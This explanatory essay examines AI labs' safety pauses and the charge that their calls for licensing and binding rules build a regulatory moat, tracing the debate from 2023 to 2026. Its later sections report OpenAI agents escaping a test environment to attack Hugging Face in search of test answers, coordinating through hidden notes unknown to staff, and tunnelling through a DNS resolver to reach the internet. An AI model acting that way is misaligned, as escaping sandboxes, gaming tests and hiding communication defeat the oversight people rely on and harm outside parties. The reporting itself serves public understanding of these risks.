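# AI Labs' Pauses, Demands for Binding Rules and the Suspicion of a Regulatory Moat

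## What a lab can ask for when it pauses, and what the moat accusation claims

On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic postponed training its next model from November until January at the earliest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced the delay and outlined a federal law that would cover every company building the most advanced systems. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", as VandeHei and Allen reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

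Regulatory capture means shaping regulation to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. Critics of AI companies often make a more specific charge, here called the moat reading: a lab talks about danger, or even stops work for a while, to win rules that shield it from competitors. A pause here means a lab's decision to stop or delay training or releasing a model for a stated safety reason. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused in September 2026 after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Anthropic paused without any such incident. Neither pause was a halt for the whole field, which Amodei considers "both infeasible and undesirable".

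A lab that pauses can ask for nothing more. It can also make a narrow request, such as for independent testing or disclosure, that stops no rival from building. Or it can call for binding rules, as Anthropic did, meaning legal requirements that rivals must meet whether or not they agree with them. The categories overlap a little, since disclosure becomes a mild binding rule if a legislature makes it compulsory.

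ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) explains that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training. In pretraining, a developer feeds a model a huge amount of text and other data and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or "weights", until the model predicts that data well. Later stages train the model to follow instructions. A lab that starts pretraining six weeks late will normally be late with the later stages too.

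The frontier means the most capable models at a given time and, by extension, the few companies that build them. Because it moves, a law can't name it permanently, so legislators have looked for a measurable substitute, usually computation. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one piece of arithmetic, such as a single multiplication, and a developer can estimate how many a training run needed. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that such laws rest on the assumption that better models come from larger pretraining runs. Companies were by then turning to another method, in which a finished model uses more computation to "reason" about each answer. A FLOP count is therefore an imperfect proxy for capability.

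An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the parameters, so anyone can run or modify it. The developer can't take it back afterwards, which makes some of the rules below much harder on open-weight developers than on a company that keeps its model on its own computers.

### From asking nothing to asking for a veto

A lab that pauses and asks for nothing puts the least burden on everyone but itself. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic has also held back general releases of new frontier models until its tools for detecting misuse improve, which delayed some launches. More than 100 technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards work, on top of dozens who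 moved earlier. A rival that carries on gains six weeks without holding back releases or reassigning staff.

A lab can also ask for disclosure rules. Under the first of Amodei's five principles, a company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, and would report any "serious incidents". Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, adds that sensitive details would go to independent evaluators or regulators. The paperwork would cost a large lab very little, but disclosure may do it more harm, since customers and competitors will read what it has to publish. Rivals would face a similar burden, though a careless company would have more to report than a careful one.

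In independent testing, outsiders examine the model. Amodei wants government agencies, or third parties they license, to test frontier models for risks in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. Developers would not need a licence. Testing costs the lab money and delays release. It imposes the same expense and delay on a rival, which may have less money and time to spare.

Amodei also asks for embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access to a lab similar to that of its employees. Anthropic voluntarily committed to this in September and has since begun working with them. A law requiring it would add little to Anthropic's burden, while a competitor that has never let outsiders in would have to start. The same facts fit both a story about a company that led by example and then asked others to catch up and a story about one that wrote its own habits into law.

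Licensing reverses the default by requiring a developer to get official permission before training or releasing a model. Established labs and newcomers both face delays and possible refusal, but a newcomer faces them before it has any revenue, and it depends on an agency that deals mostly with its larger competitors. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board as a warning. The board decided which American airlines could fly which routes, and in 40 years it never approved a new trunk carrier (a major airline).

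Unlike a lab's other possible demands, a compute threshold only determines who has to carry the duties, by applying them above a set quantity of training computation. A frontier lab exceeds any plausible threshold, so it bears the compliance costs regardless. A rival's costs depend on where the threshold is set and whether other conditions go with it. Anthropic's framework of June 2026, as Quartz (2026) reported it, combined 10^25 FLOP (ten trillion trillion operations) with a floor of $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Under a rule like that, a small company has no compliance costs, which gives it a slight advantage over the companies that do, until it grows enough to be covered.

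The strongest request is for the government to have the power to block training or release. Amodei would give it that power over models that pose an unacceptable risk, subject to a defined administrative process. Unlike under licensing, a developer could go ahead unless the government objected. This request could also hurt the lab making it more than any other, since the first model a regulator blocks might well be the leader's. A rival faces less risk while it trails the leader and more as it catches up. Regulators have a strong reason to object early to open-weight models because they can't recall published weights.

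Amodei's "speed limit" belongs at this end of the range too. It would make a company wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen give the suggested wait as 60 to 90 days; Anthropic currently imposes 14 on itself. It's unclear which labs this would hurt most. According to ABC News, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI helps with the work. A lab in that position loses more from each day of waiting than one whose models contribute less. But if every lab waits equally long, the leader tends to stay ahead.

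### Three claims inside one accusation

People who say "regulatory capture" or "moat" usually mean several things at once. It helps to pull out three of them:

- The lab's motive is commercial.
- The rule would in fact protect the lab from competitors.
- The lab exaggerates the risk.

None of these implies another, so there are eight possible combinations, and people hold quite a few of them. For example, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's advocacy gets it accused of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. Hype is exaggerating a danger for profit, while doomerism is exaggerating it out of sincere belief. Regulatory capture need not involve exaggeration, because a company can use a real danger to seek protection from competitors.

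People most often confuse the claim about motive with the claim about effect. Suppose, using invented figures, that a law made every developer pay for a $5 million safety test before releasing a model. A lab with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on one test, while a start-up with $20 million would spend 25%. That difference would protect the large lab from competition even if its head had proposed the law out of fear of engineered viruses, without thinking about start-ups. If the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the start-up would pay nothing, and the test requirement would not shield the large lab from it, even if the person who drafted the law had acted out of greed.

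Capture can also happen after a law passes. The Alpena News column describes a company that can't repeal a law taking control of the officials who enforce it, so those who campaigned for the law may have been sincere. Sacks's complaint concerns an earlier stage, the drafting, and is mainly about the effect of the rules. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," Sacks wrote, adding that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. In October, responding to a draft bill from Anthropic, Sacks had allowed that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", in a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduced. Somebody who thought the danger wholly invented would have little reason to concede that. Whether the draft would reach small companies depends on its text,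 regardless of Anthropic's sincerity.

Other critics separate the claims more openly. In *An open letter to Dario*, the software developer Gold (2026) says outright that Amodei is sincere, then asks him for a different law, which would require companies to release the weights of any model they offer to the public. Anthropic would have to publish its Fable model on the day of release. The proposal is attractive as a test because a lab that asked for such a law would stand to lose a great deal. It is harder to defend as a safety measure, because safety advocates worry about exactly those systems that people can download and customise until few guardrails remain. A lab could reject Gold's law out of greed or caution, and outsiders could not tell which from the refusal alone.

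Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for it to slow down. That commercial interest is a reason to check the company's proposals more carefully, but it doesn't establish anyone's motives. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, argues that AI needs some regulation but that the solution shouldn't be left to Anthropic and OpenAI. Noah treats the fear of regulatory capture as a reason to have somebody else write the rules.

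In the November essay, Amodei asks for federal law to be mainly a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and says that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. A firm trying to protect itself would usually ask for the opposite, so this is some evidence against the commercial reading of his motive. It is weaker evidence against the claim about effect, because a company with a large legal department can also handle fifty sets of state rules and frequent lawsuits more easily than a small one can.

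### Different listeners

A lab that decides what to say alongside a pause is speaking to several audiences, and they don't all care about the same claim.

Lawmakers write the rules, so a rule's effect should matter most to them, but the size of the risk may be what prompts them to act. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan negotiated a House bill, and LawAI's commentary on it reports that Trahan attributed her support to the announcement of the cybersecurity capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Some legislators want more from the labs than for one of them to pause alone. A September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier labs to negotiate among themselves a pacing agreement that third parties could verify, and said that this would not replace government action.

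Most of the public will never see a draft bill. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that voters in the 2026 midterm elections had shown they were "unhappy about AI". That unhappiness could help a lab that asks for rules, or it could make people less inclined to believe anything a lab tells them. Open-source developers, who publish open-weight models or build on them, read the clauses more closely. A testing duty or a veto that delays a large company could keep these developers from publishing at all. They can object to a rule for that reason and still think, as Gold does, that the person proposing it is honest.

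Support from rival labs complicates the moat accusation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei's September essay within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed its direction. On 30 November Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published their own proposal for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. OpenAI's support does not fit easily with the idea that the rules are meant to protect Anthropic from OpenAI. It is consistent with rules that protect the present leaders as a group from newcomers, which is closer to what Sacks alleges, but it is equally consistent with the leaders all fearing the same thing.

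People who work on AI safety usually make the opposite complaint, that labs ask for too little. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees with Amodei on state law and liability but calls the standard that Anthropic sets for itself "woefully inadequate". Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it hurts the company. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) treats the bill that Sacks found too broad as a sign that Anthropic would settle for too little, so a lab can't satisfy both critics just by asking for more regulation or just by asking for less.

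Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026), a South Korean market report, attributes the rise partly to greater trust in the company and partly to bargain hunting, after the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before. Someone who already believes the moat accusation could instead take the rise as confirmation, because a moat makes a company more attractive to investors. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also gained 7.4% that day.

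## How open-source advocates and competitors answered the licensing calls of 2023

Critics had made most of the arguments for the moat accusation by the end of 2023, three years before Anthropic's pause. Many of them were reacting to the testimony of OpenAI's Sam Altman before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, when he asked the government to license the most capable AI models. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November and GPT-4, its best model at the time, in March. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI entrepreneur who often criticises the field, also testified. Senator Dick Durbin called the hearing historic because he couldn't recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

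### What Altman proposed

Altman became more specific as the morning went on, as the official transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) shows. In his opening statement he only suggested that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above some threshold of capability. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a licence, and asked whether an agency should be able to grant AI licences and take them away. Altman said yes. When Senator John Kennedy asked for concrete rules in plain English, Altman listed three:

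- A new agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence.
- Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, for example on whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers.
- Independent experts would check that a model met the standards, so nobody would have to rely on the company or the agency alone.

A licensing law also has to define who needs a licence, and Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman on that. Altman thought a compute threshold would be easiest, though he wasn't sure it would be best. He expected the number to change, and said it might go down as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do. But a developer can estimate the computation before a training run and can't be certain what the model will be able to do until afterwards. A capability threshold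 therefore suits a licence to release a model much better than a licence to train one, and Altman had asked for controls on both.

Altman's examples of capabilities also varied in breadth. Helping to create novel biological agents is fairly narrow, but his other example was the ability to persuade, manipulate or influence a person's behaviour or beliefs. Marcus had already told the senators about research in which language models changed their users' views, so this test, read literally, might have covered ChatGPT itself and perhaps some quite small models. In fairness, Altman had asked to answer in writing, and Ossoff told him he was only opining.

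Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that a new law shouldn't stop smaller companies, open-source models or researchers working at a smaller scale. When Senator Peter Welch later asked what could go wrong with a regulatory agency, Altman named a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". He said the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, though smaller developers would still have to comply with some rules, which he didn't specify. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for much more powerful future systems and that current models didn't need it.

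IBM's Montgomery disagreed with him at the same hearing. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, such as in elections, and to rely on existing regulators. She didn't think a new agency was necessary, though she allowed that some tools might need a licence. Graham found this hard to understand. But many open-source advocates came to a similar position, because a rule about uses leaves people free to build and publish models.

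### Why the GPT-5 remark wasn't a pause

Senator Josh Hawley asked the witnesses about an open letter from that March calling for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman said the letter framed the issue wrongly. He preferred safety standards to a "calendar-clock pause". He said, "We are not currently training what will be GPT-5", and added that OpenAI had no plans to do so in the next six months.

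Altman didn't give a safety reason for this gap, though it can sound like the pause the letter asked for. He told Hawley that OpenAI saw nothing that would stop it from training the next model, and he didn't promise to wait. The delay may have been due to a shortage of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Altman told both Hawley and Ossoff that OpenAI had so few that it would welcome people using its products less. Meanwhile, developers and subscribers kept paying for its existing models.

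The months before GPT-4's release come closer to a real pause. Altman testified that OpenAI had waited more than six months after finishing the training, and spent the time on evaluations and on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI presumably gave something up by waiting, but it was no longer doing so when he asked for licences. He also wanted to build future standards on the ones OpenAI had used for GPT-4, which a suspicious listener could take as asking the government to adopt the company's own procedures.

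### The Google memo

Twelve days before the hearing, Patel and Ahmad (2023) had published an internal Google document on the website of their firm, SemiAnalysis, under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. They noted that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) identified the employee as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, and reported that the document had appeared inside Google in early April. The "moat" in the title refers to a term that the investor Warren Buffett made famous.

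Sernau thought that Google and OpenAI were both losing to open source. In early March, somebody leaked the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA, and within weeks outsiders had adapted it to follow instructions and run on a laptop. They could do this cheaply with a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Much of a language model consists of large grids of numbers. Retraining a grid of 5,000 by 5,000, for example, means adjusting 25 million numbers. With LoRA, a developer leaves the grid unchanged and learns a correction to it, which comes from multiplying two thin grids together. If these are 5,000 by 2 and 2 by 5,000, they contain only 20,000 numbers in total. Sernau put the cost of such an update at about $100 for the most popular model sizes.

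Sernau cited Vicuna, a model that cost $300 to train and seemed to match Google's chatbot Bard, although he called the evaluation method suspect. He also cited a test in which researchers at Berkeley asked people to compare their $100 model Koala with ChatGPT. More than half the time, people preferred Koala or had no preference. Sernau concluded that customers wouldn't pay for a restricted model if a comparable one was free and unrestricted.

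So people who had read the memo and then watched Altman ask for licences already had a motive to attribute to him. Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat* made the connection a week after the hearing. It argued that companies often welcome regulation once they are large and fear newcomers, because compliance costs burden smaller rivals most. It quoted a passage noting that Mark Zuckerberg had told senators in 2018 that he was open to more oversight, so the event Durbin called historic had a precedent. Techdirt allowed that there might be a place for some rules, but thought the executives "really just want Congress to build them a moat".

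The memo is weaker evidence for this than it looks. It came from Google, and it doesn't show what Altman believed. Sernau advised cooperating with open-source developers and publishing the weights of some small models, and he didn't propose any lobbying. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, later said he thought the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, published in July 2023, Jeremy Howard rated the best open models as equal to the cheaper, second-tier commercial ones and below GPT-4. Howard is a founder of the research group fast.ai and a strong supporter of open source, so he had no reason to understate their quality.

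Altman's licence would also have been a poor fit for its supposed purpose of defending against the threat Sernau described. Sernau was worried about $100 modifications of fairly small models. The licence would apply only above a high threshold, and Altman said he wanted to spare small open-source projects, so it wouldn't stop anyone from making another Vicuna.

I think the charge survives in a more careful form, though.

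Hobbyists can modify a model cheaply, but only after somebody has paid for the expensive pretraining. If the next LLaMA were above the threshold and the licensing agency didn't let Meta publish the weights, hobbyists would have nothing new to modify. OpenAI would then be protected from their competition, even though the hobbyists themselves would never have to apply for a licence.

### OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels

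Near the end of the hearing, its chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, said that many industries say they favour rules and then oppose every actual rule, but he sensed that these witnesses were different. On 20 June, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) gave people a reason to doubt that. TIME magazine had used freedom of information requests to obtain European Commission records of OpenAI's contacts with officials about the EU's AI Act.

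Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022, and the company sent a seven-page white paper that September. The draft law reserved its strictest duties, including human oversight and traceability, for "high risk" systems. OpenAI argued that a general-purpose model like GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, even if somebody could use it in a high-risk way. It recommended scrapping an amendment that would have put some generated text and images in the high-risk category. It wanted exceptions for certain uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a teacher to choose from. It also asked to be allowed to make quick safety updates to a model without a long official assessment first.

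The text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 left out the amendment and didn't treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo. Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction, so it's impossible to tell from the documents how much of this was due to OpenAI. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had commented at policymakers' request and supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

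This is good evidence that OpenAI's enthusiasm for regulation had limits, but it is less clear whether it supports the moat reading. A company that wanted to bury its competitors in compliance costs would have had some reason to welcome strict duties for every general-purpose model, since it could afford them better than a start-up could. OpenAI asked for lighter duties, which would have helped smaller developers too. The documents best fit a company that prefers strict rules for future models and light ones for the products it already sells. Altman said much the same to Hirono, and someone could hold that view out of self-interest or because they thought GPT-3 was fairly harmless.

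The Parliament's treatment of "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large amounts of data, does help the accusers. Its text put them in a separate category with a shorter list of duties. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported this change, while Howard feared that the Act could effectively ban open-source foundation models. The change OpenAI welcomed may therefore have threatened people who publish their models' weights.

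### Four objections to licensing

Some critics thought that a licence would make it harder to enter the market. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, wrote that requiring a licence to train models would "further concentrate power in the hands of a few", in a post that Techdirt reproduced. The economist Joshua Gans called licensing a classic restriction on entry that antitrust law couldn't undo because the government would be imposing it. He treated the suspicion that OpenAI intended this separately. If it was a ploy, he thought, it could work through takeovers, because a successful start-up would have to choose between going through the licensing process and selling itself to a company that already had a licence.

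Altman's exemption partly addresses this, but a start-up would need a licence once it tried to match the leaders, just when it began to worry them. The fee probably wouldn't matter much by then, since Howard put the cost of training GPT-4 at around $100 million, and anyone who can spend that can pay for an application. Delay and the risk of refusal would matter more. The fixed-cost argument therefore gets weaker as the threshold rises, but the worry about an agency's discretion remains.

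Howard's own main argument was that nobody can license open models in any meaningful way. He was reviewing *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper from that summer with several authors connected to OpenAI and Google, which suggested licensing the release of frontier models and possibly their development. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, so no developer can guarantee that nobody will misuse it.
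2. A regulator who insists on a guarantee has to keep people away from the model itself and let them use only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT.
3. An open-weight model can't meet that standard, even if its developer trained it in exactly the same way as an approved closed one, because anyone can modify it.
4. The few companies with full access would then have far more power than everyone else, including the governments trying to regulate them.
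5. Other people would try to get that power by training their own models, stealing the weights or taking over the licensing board.

Howard thought this would be tolerable if AI proved only moderately important, because the result would be some capture of a valuable market. He thought it would be disastrous if AI became as powerful as feared in the white paper. His argument therefore gets stronger as the danger grows, which is unusual among the critics of 2023. He also cited an estimate that transformative AI had less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. That estimate now looks too low, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

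The first step of Howard's argument seems right. His claim that developing a model can't be harmful, because models do no harm until somebody uses them, is weaker. The model behind OpenAI's pause of September 2026 got around security safeguards while it was still internal. If Howard replied that running a model inside a company is already a use, then rules about uses would have to apply inside the lab before release, which is much of what the licensing proposals were meant to do. His alternatives (liability, disclosure, and rules for high-risk applications) work better for harm that somebody causes with a finished product.

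A third objection, raised at the hearing itself, was that the large companies would end up writing or running the rules. Marcus warned of regulatory capture, by which he meant rules so burdensome that "only the big players can do it". Hawley said that agencies usually get captured by the interests they regulate, and suggested letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Blumenthal warned that the companies would "run circles around" an agency without enough scientific expertise. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to send the senator recommendations of qualified people.

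You don't have to distrust Altman to share these concerns. Marcus, who brought up regulatory capture, also told the senators that he could tell from sitting beside Altman that Altman's fears were sincere. Altman testified that he had no equity in OpenAI, which removes one simple financial motive for him, though not necessarily for the company's investors. Howard likewise saw no contradiction in labs warning about AI while building it, since they believed they needed the best models to study the risks. He thanked one of the white paper's authors for helping him strengthen his critique.

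The remaining objection was that the labs overstated the risk, and critics combined it with an attack on motives more often than they did the others. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen drew on an old story from economics about Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was wicked, and bootleggers wanted the ban because they sold alcohol illegally. Andreessen cast people who sincerely worried about AI as the Baptists, and chief executives who would profit if regulation protected them from start-ups and open source as the bootleggers. In late October Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were stoking fears of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman,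 Hassabis and Amodei on social media of attempting regulatory capture. Jeffries, in *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, wrote of "legal moat makers" who wanted to make sure that nobody could compete with them.

If the risk really is small, a licence isn't worth its costs, whatever the motives behind it.

People also call this behaviour pulling up the ladder, meaning that a company climbs to the top and then stops others from following. The image is surprisingly rare in the main texts of 2023. Techdirt, Gans and Jeffries all wrote about moats, and Howard wrote about centralisation and capture. The only mention of a ladder at the Senate hearing was Graham's remark about suing the manufacturer of a defective one.

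### The replies, and the critics' own interests

Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that May, replied to Ng on social media that he had quit so that he could speak freely about the threat, which didn't fit the idea of a big-tech conspiracy. This is a good defence of Hinton but a weaker one of the companies, because Ng's complaint was about them, and in Andreessen's story the Baptists are sincere anyway. LeCun had similarly said that Hinton and his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio were giving ammunition to the people lobbying against open research.

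Bengio, a professor in Montreal, largely accepted the worry about concentration. In an essay for the *Journal of Democracy* that autumn, he proposed that a network of nonprofit labs, independent of companies and under democratic oversight, should work on defences against dangerous AI. This addressed the concern about the effects of licensing, and it would be an odd proposal from someone who wanted to protect OpenAI or Google.

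Hassabis had the harder job because he ran one of the labs LeCun had accused and, unlike Hinton, couldn't point to anything he had given up. He told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments, that Google DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture, and that it was important to start discussing the regulation of superhuman AI early.

These exchanges took place around the UK's AI Safety Summit in early November. Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023) called that week an important moment in the debate, partly because President Biden had just issued an executive order on AI. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* came out at about the same time. According to DistilINFO, LeCun signed it with 70 others, and the list later grew to 1,821 names. The signatories accepted that open models carry risks, but argued that closed models do too, that public scrutiny makes technology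 safer, and that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power. They didn't accuse anyone of bad faith, and they acknowledged disagreeing among themselves about how to release open models.

Quite a few of them had something to gain from openness. Besides LeCun and Ng, the list includes a co-founder of Hugging Face, three people from the French open-model company Mistral AI and a partner at Andreessen's investment firm. Sernau had called Meta the one clear winner from the LLaMA leak, because outsiders were now improving its technology for free. *Open for Business*, a paper from that September, examined who was arguing for and against open AI in the regulation debate, and found that technology companies used the word "open" too broadly and without defining it clearly.

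*Open for Business* (2023) also traces how OpenAI's position on openness shifted as it went from a nonprofit to a partner of Microsoft. If a commercial interest discredited Altman's call for licences, it would also discredit Meta's call for openness. Scholars and digital rights campaigners signed the statement too, and the arguments about effects should get the same answer whoever makes them.

### A demand without a pause

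"Nobody's pausing," Senator Cory Booker told the hearing, and he was right about the labs that wanted regulation. OpenAI kept selling GPT-4 while it asked for licences, and critics accused it of seeking a regulatory moat. No lab had stopped something before asking for binding rules, so the events of 2023 can't show whether critics would have reacted differently to one that had. OpenAI also made its demand within weeks of the Google memo and at the height of ChatGPT's success, so it's hard to say how much of the suspicion came from the demand alone.

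The critics' predictions about the effects of licensing also went untested, because Congress never created the proposed agency. President Biden's executive order required developers to report very large training runs but not to get a licence, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Altman lost little by calling for licensing or by later changing his mind. When he testified to the Senate again in May 2025, Fortune (2025) found his message very different from that of 2023: he now wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". The change makes it easier to doubt how firmly he had held the earlier view. It also counts against the idea that OpenAI was relying on a licence to protect it, because it still had competitors to fear and so had good reason to keep asking for one.

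## The case for pausing and asking nothing of rivals

In 2023 the labs that asked for binding rules kept working. A lab can instead stop work without asking its rivals or the government for anything.

A lab that pauses its own training and asks nothing of its rivals is hard to accuse of building a regulatory moat. It decides what it trains, so it can pause without a law, a licence or a competitor's consent. Its rivals keep going in the meantime, so any commercial advantage goes to them. The lab has proposed no rule that could shield it from competition, and anyone who suspects a commercial motive has to explain how a company profits by giving its competitors time. Critics can still claim that the lab exaggerates the danger, though that claim is a bit strained when acting on the exaggeration puts the lab at a disadvantage.

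A lab can also act faster and more precisely than a legislature. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company restricted its research systems immediately after a security incident, then reviewed the affected work item by item to decide what could safely restart. Lawmakers would first have had to agree on which models and experiments to cover.

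### Sacks's challenge

In September 2026 David Sacks challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to act on this argument, just after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, which called for the leading companies to slow down together. Sacks replied that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier, so the "easiest way not to build superintelligence" was for them "to agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told them to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop demanding an approval process that would override product liability, the law that lets people sue over harm from a defective product. If they insisted on their own regulatory framework, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (quoted in Erick Erickson's 2026 Patriot Post column, *Against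 AI Regulatory Capture*).

Sacks expanded on this in a Bloomberg interview on 14 September. According to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview, he called product safety a basic duty that companies shouldn't trade for exemptions from antitrust or liability law. He said it felt as though they were bargaining with the government. But he thought some standards for transparency and auditing were a good idea, provided the auditors had no ties to any AI company.

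American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a pact between Anthropic and OpenAI not to build something could easily look like one. A lab that stops on its own makes no agreement, so it needs no waiver. Sacks's advice therefore works well for a single lab but less well for two labs acting together, which is what Amodei wanted.

Sacks's challenge was mostly a test of whether the labs meant what they said. He wasn't hoping for a pause himself, and told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Others had already challenged the labs in the same way. In late July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down*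 (2026), the immediate criticisms included regulatory capture and the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

That complaint is reasonable even if you think the danger is real. If a company's leaders say the field should slow down but the company carries on at full speed, it should explain why. OpenAI was better placed than most to do so, because it had already stopped some of its work.

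### OpenAI's August announcement

In July, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. They were looking for the answers to the test, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that thousands of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had found a way out, and hundreds of them joined the attack. OpenAI discovered them on 20 July. The agents had been leaving one another notes on a message board for months without the staff knowing.

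OpenAI gave a second reason for slowing down in its post of 18 August. An unreleased model called Astra, which hadn't taken part in the attack, showed signs of reaching the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own policy on dangerous capabilities. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the framework committed the company to pausing development at that level.

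The pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may run code and use tools throughout, so it can do damage long before release. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, its largest planned run and a significant share of the work involving Astra were still on hold. Smaller training runs, evaluations and product work continued.

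Kahn dates the start of the two-week halt to late July. If that's right, it began before 7 August, when OpenAI determined that Astra might be at the critical level, so the Hugging Face attack is the likelier trigger, though OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The halt would also have been over by the time the company announced it. OpenAI didn't reply when Reuters asked when the slowdown had begun (*OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

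The terms for restarting the largest run were vague. OpenAI would use smaller runs to study how the model behaved, check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". It didn't say how much evidence would be enough, and it named no outside judge. Its new procedure for everyday monitoring was much more exact. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of spotting worrying activity. If the teams on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to stop whatever is running. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the work it monitors.

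The post doesn't ask for a law, or for anything from rivals. OpenAI's leaders went slightly further elsewhere that day. Altman wrote that the entire field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that it was important to start building tools for coordinating this kind of pacing across labs and countries. Both men were expressing hopes about the future, and neither statement required rivals to do anything. The August pause is about as close as a large company is likely to come to pausing without making demands.

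### The second pause

On 20 September another OpenAI agent got out. It was doing a test that involved searching for information, and it wasn't supposed to have internet access, but it could reach a DNS resolver, the service that looks up the numerical address behind a website's name. Kahn explains that the agent found it could use the resolver to send queries to a public chatbot. August's security measures had left this gap open.

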